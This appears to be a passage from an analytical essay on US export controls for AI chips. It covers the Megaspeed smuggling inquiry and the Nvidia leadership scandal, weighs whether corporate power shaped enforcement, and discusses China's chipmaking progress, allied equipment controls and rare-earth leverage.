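Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company that accounts for much of the alleged smuggling, began as a spin-off from a Chinese gaming business. The US government has investigated it since 2024 on suspicion of diverting Nvidia chips to China. According to a joint statement by the Department of Justice (2026) and the Commerce Department on 17 November 2026, Commerce opened the inquiry after noticing suspicious activity, and in May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list,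 and BIS agents and Singaporean officials inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

The statement did not explain why Commerce had not put Megaspeed on the Entity List. Senator Tom Cotton had asked Lutnick to investigate the company in October 2025, according to Freedom Bunker's *Megablacklisted* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that his department, the Pentagon, the State Department and the trade representative had supported a listing for months, but Commerce "has the pen". Commerce added nobody to the list between October 2025 and 23 November 2026. Reuters had reported in June that the administration was holding off on listing more than 100 companies that officials had flagged as security risks, including the Chinese developer DeepSeek, to avoid raising tensions with Beijing, according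 to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

The matter became a public row in November 2026 because of a scandal at Nvidia. Jensen Huang admitted to an affair with Alice Huang, whom some US officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. He resigned on 12 November. Over the next eleven days:

- Bessent blamed Commerce on television for the missing listing (13 November).
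- BIS issued its rule on remote access (16 November).
- Nvidia announced that it had stopped its licensed shipments to China, and its chairman said the board did not intend to bring Huang back (17 November).
- Senator Pete Ricketts proposed a bill that would have made Commerce decide on Megaspeed within 30 days.
- Commerce listed Megaspeed and six other companies, and Nvidia's board reinstated Huang after Trump intervened (23 November).

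Most of the serious claims are still allegations. The table draws on coverage in The Korea Times, MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* and NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*.

| Allegation | Who makes it | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed diverted restricted chips to China | US investigators suspect it | No charges; Megaspeed denies wrongdoing |
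| Megaspeed bought $4.6 billion of Nvidia equipment and rented much of it to Alibaba | Press reports, partly from trade records | Alibaba denies that its listed unit, Apex, diverted restricted chips |
| Alice Huang worked for Chinese intelligence | US officials quoted in newspapers | Officials disagree, and the attorney general said investigators had reached no conclusion; Beijing calls the claim groundless |
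| Nvidia influenced Commerce's investigation | Democratic lawmakers are investigating whether it did | No finding |

In listing the seven companies, BIS said there was a significant risk that they were or would become involved in diversion, which is a much lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. Even the allegation about Alibaba may not describe diversion, since the rented chips need not have entered China, and until November many companies believed such rentals were legal.

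Nvidia was slow to acknowledge the wider problem of chip smuggling. In May 2025, the month Commerce asked for its records, Huang said publicly that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" (CBS News, *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China*). When House committees questioned him on 1 December 2026, he could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed or what checks it had made, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026). Two days later he told senators he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips into China (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He maintains that he did not think Megaspeed was doing so and that Nvidia has complied with the law.

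Some supporters of tighter controls doubted that the listing would achieve much. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, pointed out that BIS had omitted a footnote that normally extends a listing to foreign-made goods. Since TSMC makes nearly all of Nvidia's AI chips in Taiwan, he thought Megaspeed might still be able to buy them. BIS replied that its general rules already cover advanced chips made anywhere. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* largely supports BIS's position on advanced chips and identifies a gap only for weaker ones. That seems right, because the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing does not depend on the footnote.

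### A choice, or what officials dared to do

Sceptics can explain both episodes as choices. BIS restricted the H20 without a grace period, and it listed Megaspeed within two weeks of the scandal after leaving it alone for more than a year. BIS gained no new legal powers in those two weeks, and the same officials had the same statute in October, so it seems they could have listed the company then.

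Someone who agreed with Strange would accept all this and ask why officials chose as they did. ChinaTechNews' *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) reports one answer from Trump, who defended Lutnick as being careful not to upset China. That answer describes pressure from another government, which a sceptic would expect. Strange's argument needs evidence that companies or markets were setting the limits.

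Nvidia certainly had access. Huang had lobbied for months before the H200 decision. According to WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026), the company reportedly gave $25 million towards Trump's White House ballroom, and Huang testified that the White House had asked for the money. Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its 'no sell'* relays unproven allegations by The New York Times that Lutnick tried to weaken the chip restrictions, and that the operator of a planned Malaysian data centre for a Chinese company is a client of the financial firm his sons run.

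Nvidia's access to officials is only circumstantial evidence that it shaped the policy. The case for its influence is fairly good on the H200, because Kessler defended the change in terms very similar to Huang's. The case is weaker on Megaspeed, because fear of Beijing would explain the delay even without Nvidia's influence.

Trump also had influence over Nvidia. He said of Huang's return that the board had done "what we wanted them to do", according to WFTV's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*. A president who can help choose the head of the world's most valuable supplier of AI chips has not obviously lost power to it. But Trump told an interviewer that the directors became easy to convince once the share price had dropped. He treated Huang's job as a matter of American economic security, and it seems unlikely that a president would do that for a small company. When one firm matters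 this much to the stock market, officials probably hesitate to hurt it.

Companies also affect policy because governments depend on them for information. Commerce had to ask Nvidia who had bought its chips, so it relied partly on a company that earned money from the sales. Huang now says that no company can stop smuggling alone and that industry and government have to share information. He also insists, in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), that "the U.S. government sets policy" and Nvidia's job is to comply.

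If chips kept flowing after several years of strict enforcement, that would support the hyperglobalists. Strange's argument, by contrast, implies that enforcement will weaken again when it begins to cost important companies money, whether or not it was working.

Enforcement has so far been uneven. The Justice Department counts 17 defendants in six smuggling investigations under Trump and an eighteen-fold rise in export penalties over the Biden years, but in the same period Commerce went more than 13 months without adding to the Entity List.

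Strict controls also cost little in late 2026. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that the remote-access rule could take $44 billion to $62 billion from Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the following year, but Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the rule would not reduce total revenue because demand for the newest chips exceeded supply. Nvidia can sell other customers the chips that Chinese customers are not allowed to rent. If demand weakens and the rule starts to cost Nvidia sales, sceptics expect officials to keep it as long as they think it protects security, while Strange's readers would expect exemptions.

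Congress may provide a clearer test of whether controls wear out. By late November several bills, including the AI Overwatch Act, were on course to become part of the annual defence bill. The AI Overwatch Act would let Congress review advanced chip sales to China much as it reviews arms sales, making it harder for a president to relax the rules in return for a trade concession. If Congress passed the limits and then allowed one exception after another, the pressure to relax controls would have persisted despite the change in who decides.

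### Whether China would have built its own chips anyway

Restoring a relaxed control is useful only if China still needs foreign chips by then. Huang argues that a sales ban pushes China to develop its own industry and gives Huawei an opening to compete with Nvidia. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2026 that Chinese leaders are "determined to develop their native chip industry one way or another". He thinks this will take them many years and that selling them chips in the meantime only helps them. Both have a commercial interest, since Nvidia wants the Chinese market and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers for customers.

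The history supports Amodei on China's intentions. Beijing set up its national chipmaking fund in 2014, eight years before the first broad American controls on AI chips. Huang has a better case that controls speed up Chinese chipmaking. A third round of the fund in 2024 was worth 344 billion yuan, about as much as the first two together. A ban also gives Chinese chipmakers customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia, and working with customers helps them improve their designs and software.

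But Huang's remedy can work only if Beijing lets in enough American chips to make China dependent on them. When Washington offered the H200, Beijing itself protected Huawei from competition by limiting purchases. The limits also suggest that Chinese chips were still inferior, because officials would have little need to hold back H200s if Chinese companies preferred domestic chips.

Huawei's published plans support the same conclusion. In September 2025 the company said its Ascend 960, due in late 2027, would perform 2,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. That is about the speed of Nvidia's H100 from 2022. Huawei compensates for its slower chips by linking very large numbers of them into one system, which uses more electricity.

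Quantity is the bigger constraint. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, although some outside estimates were several times higher. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output in 2026 will be up to 4 per cent of Nvidia's. If Huawei starts at 4 per cent and triples its output every year, while Nvidia's output grows 2.5-fold a year, as the world's total has done recently, Huawei would be making about 10 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia after five years. To match Nvidia by then, Huawei's output would have to grow almost five-fold a year.

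China does not need to match Nvidia's output, because Nvidia supplies the whole world. A tenth as much could be plenty for the Chinese military and a few leading developers.

Two shortages hold Huawei back. Its manufacturer, the Chinese foundry SMIC, cannot buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, so it prints fine patterns in several passes on older ones, which takes longer and spoils more chips. Huawei is also short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory stacked beside an AI chip, which mostly comes from South Korea. The Chinese memory maker CXMT is trying to produce it. The Trump administration kept CXMT and other companies off the Entity List to calm relations with Beijing, and that decision may make the chip controls lose their effect sooner.

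Huang's argument about finished chips does not apply well to the machines that make them. Selling chips to China reduces its companies' need for domestic ones, but selling it chipmaking machines helps it produce its own. Officials can consistently allow chip sales and forbid equipment sales. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told senators in June 2026 that the equipment controls were crucial to keeping the American lead, which he said could be reversed.

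Those controls may not last indefinitely either. Reuters reported in December 2025 that engineers in Shenzhen had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine. It had not yet made a working chip, and people close to the project thought 2030 was a realistic date for that. If they are right, the equipment controls will have held China back for more than a decade since the Dutch government first withheld ASML's machine in 2019. If a Chinese foundry is mass-producing chips on such machines by 2028, hyperglobalists will have a much stronger case.

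### Dutch, Japanese and Taiwanese cooperation

The Dutch company ASML, not an American one, makes the most important chipmaking machine, which uses extreme ultraviolet light. Reuters reported in January 2020 that the Dutch government had granted ASML a licence in 2018 to send one to a Chinese customer, but let the licence lapse in 2019 under American pressure, before the machine had shipped. In 2023 the Netherlands also began to require licences for some machines of the older type that SMIC uses. Japan, whose companies make much of the other equipment and many of the chemicals, restricted 23 types of equipment in the same year. Chinese foundries bought heavily while they still could, and China provided more than a third of ASML's sales in 2024. The delay between the American rules of October 2022 and the allies' rules therefore weakened the control.

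Taiwan has to control what its factories make and for whom. In 2024 TSMC discovered that a chip it had made for another Chinese designer had ended up in a Huawei AI processor. Analysts later estimated that Huawei had obtained about two million such chips, so part of what is counted as Chinese output in 2024 and 2025 came from Taiwan. In June 2025 the Taiwanese government added Huawei and SMIC to its own list of companies to which exports require a permit.

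Washington can use the foreign direct product rule when allies will not act, but it generally prefers to reach agreement with them. In December 2024 it exempted Japan and the Netherlands from a new equipment rule because they had comparable controls. Allied officials face pressure from companies such as ASML and Tokyo Electron, as American officials do from Nvidia. After the H200 decision, a Dutch minister could reasonably ask why ASML should give up Chinese sales while Nvidia was seeking more of them.

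China can also punish the smaller allies. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in Nijmegen. Beijing blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, carmakers began to run short of simple chips, and the Dutch suspended their intervention in November.

Cooperation has failed on the American side as well. Singapore helped BIS to inspect Megaspeed. RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026) reports that Singapore also held Alice Huang's passport for eight months while it sought American help in tracing servers, and that two people familiar with the case described limited cooperation from Washington. RedState is a partisan site and its sources are anonymous, so this needs confirmation. If it is accurate, Singapore was trying harder at that point than the United States to enforce American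 rules.

### Rare earths

Rare earths are a group of metals used in strong magnets, which go into cars, missiles and chipmaking machines. China refines about 90 per cent of the world's supply. In April 2025 it responded to American tariffs by requiring export licences for seven of them, and some carmakers in the United States and Europe soon had to stop production lines. The two countries agreed a trade truce in June, and the United States then said it would allow sales of the H20 chip to China again.

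In late September 2025 BIS extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed ones, which would have made it harder for a listed firm to buy through a subsidiary. On 9 October China announced far wider controls, which would have required a licence even for some goods made abroad with tiny amounts of Chinese rare earths. They resembled the American foreign direct product rule. Three weeks later Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea, and each side agreed to suspend its new measure for a year.

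This is the clearest case of outside pressure changing an American chip control. BIS had the authority to apply its ownership rule, and there is no evidence that the rule was unenforceable. Washington gave it up because China could stop American factories. Sceptics can call this an ordinary bargain between governments, and they are right that markets did not force it. The case also confirms the transformationalist expectation that a country with its own chokepoint can push back, which Malaysia or Kenya could not have done.

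Pressure to relax controls does not always work. BIS issued the remote-access rule on the day Trump left for China to meet Xi, according to bdnews24 (2026), and China's commerce ministry promised unspecified countermeasures. With Nvidia in disgrace and Congress angry, holding back on controls had become more politically damaging at home than a year earlier.

China's control over rare earths may wear out too. The Pentagon became a large shareholder in the American rare-earth producer MP Materials in July 2025 and guaranteed it a minimum price. Japan started earlier, after China held up its supplies during a dispute in 2010. It paid for mines abroad, built up stocks and found ways to use less. In a little over a decade, it cut China's share of its rare-earth imports from about 90 per cent to about 60.
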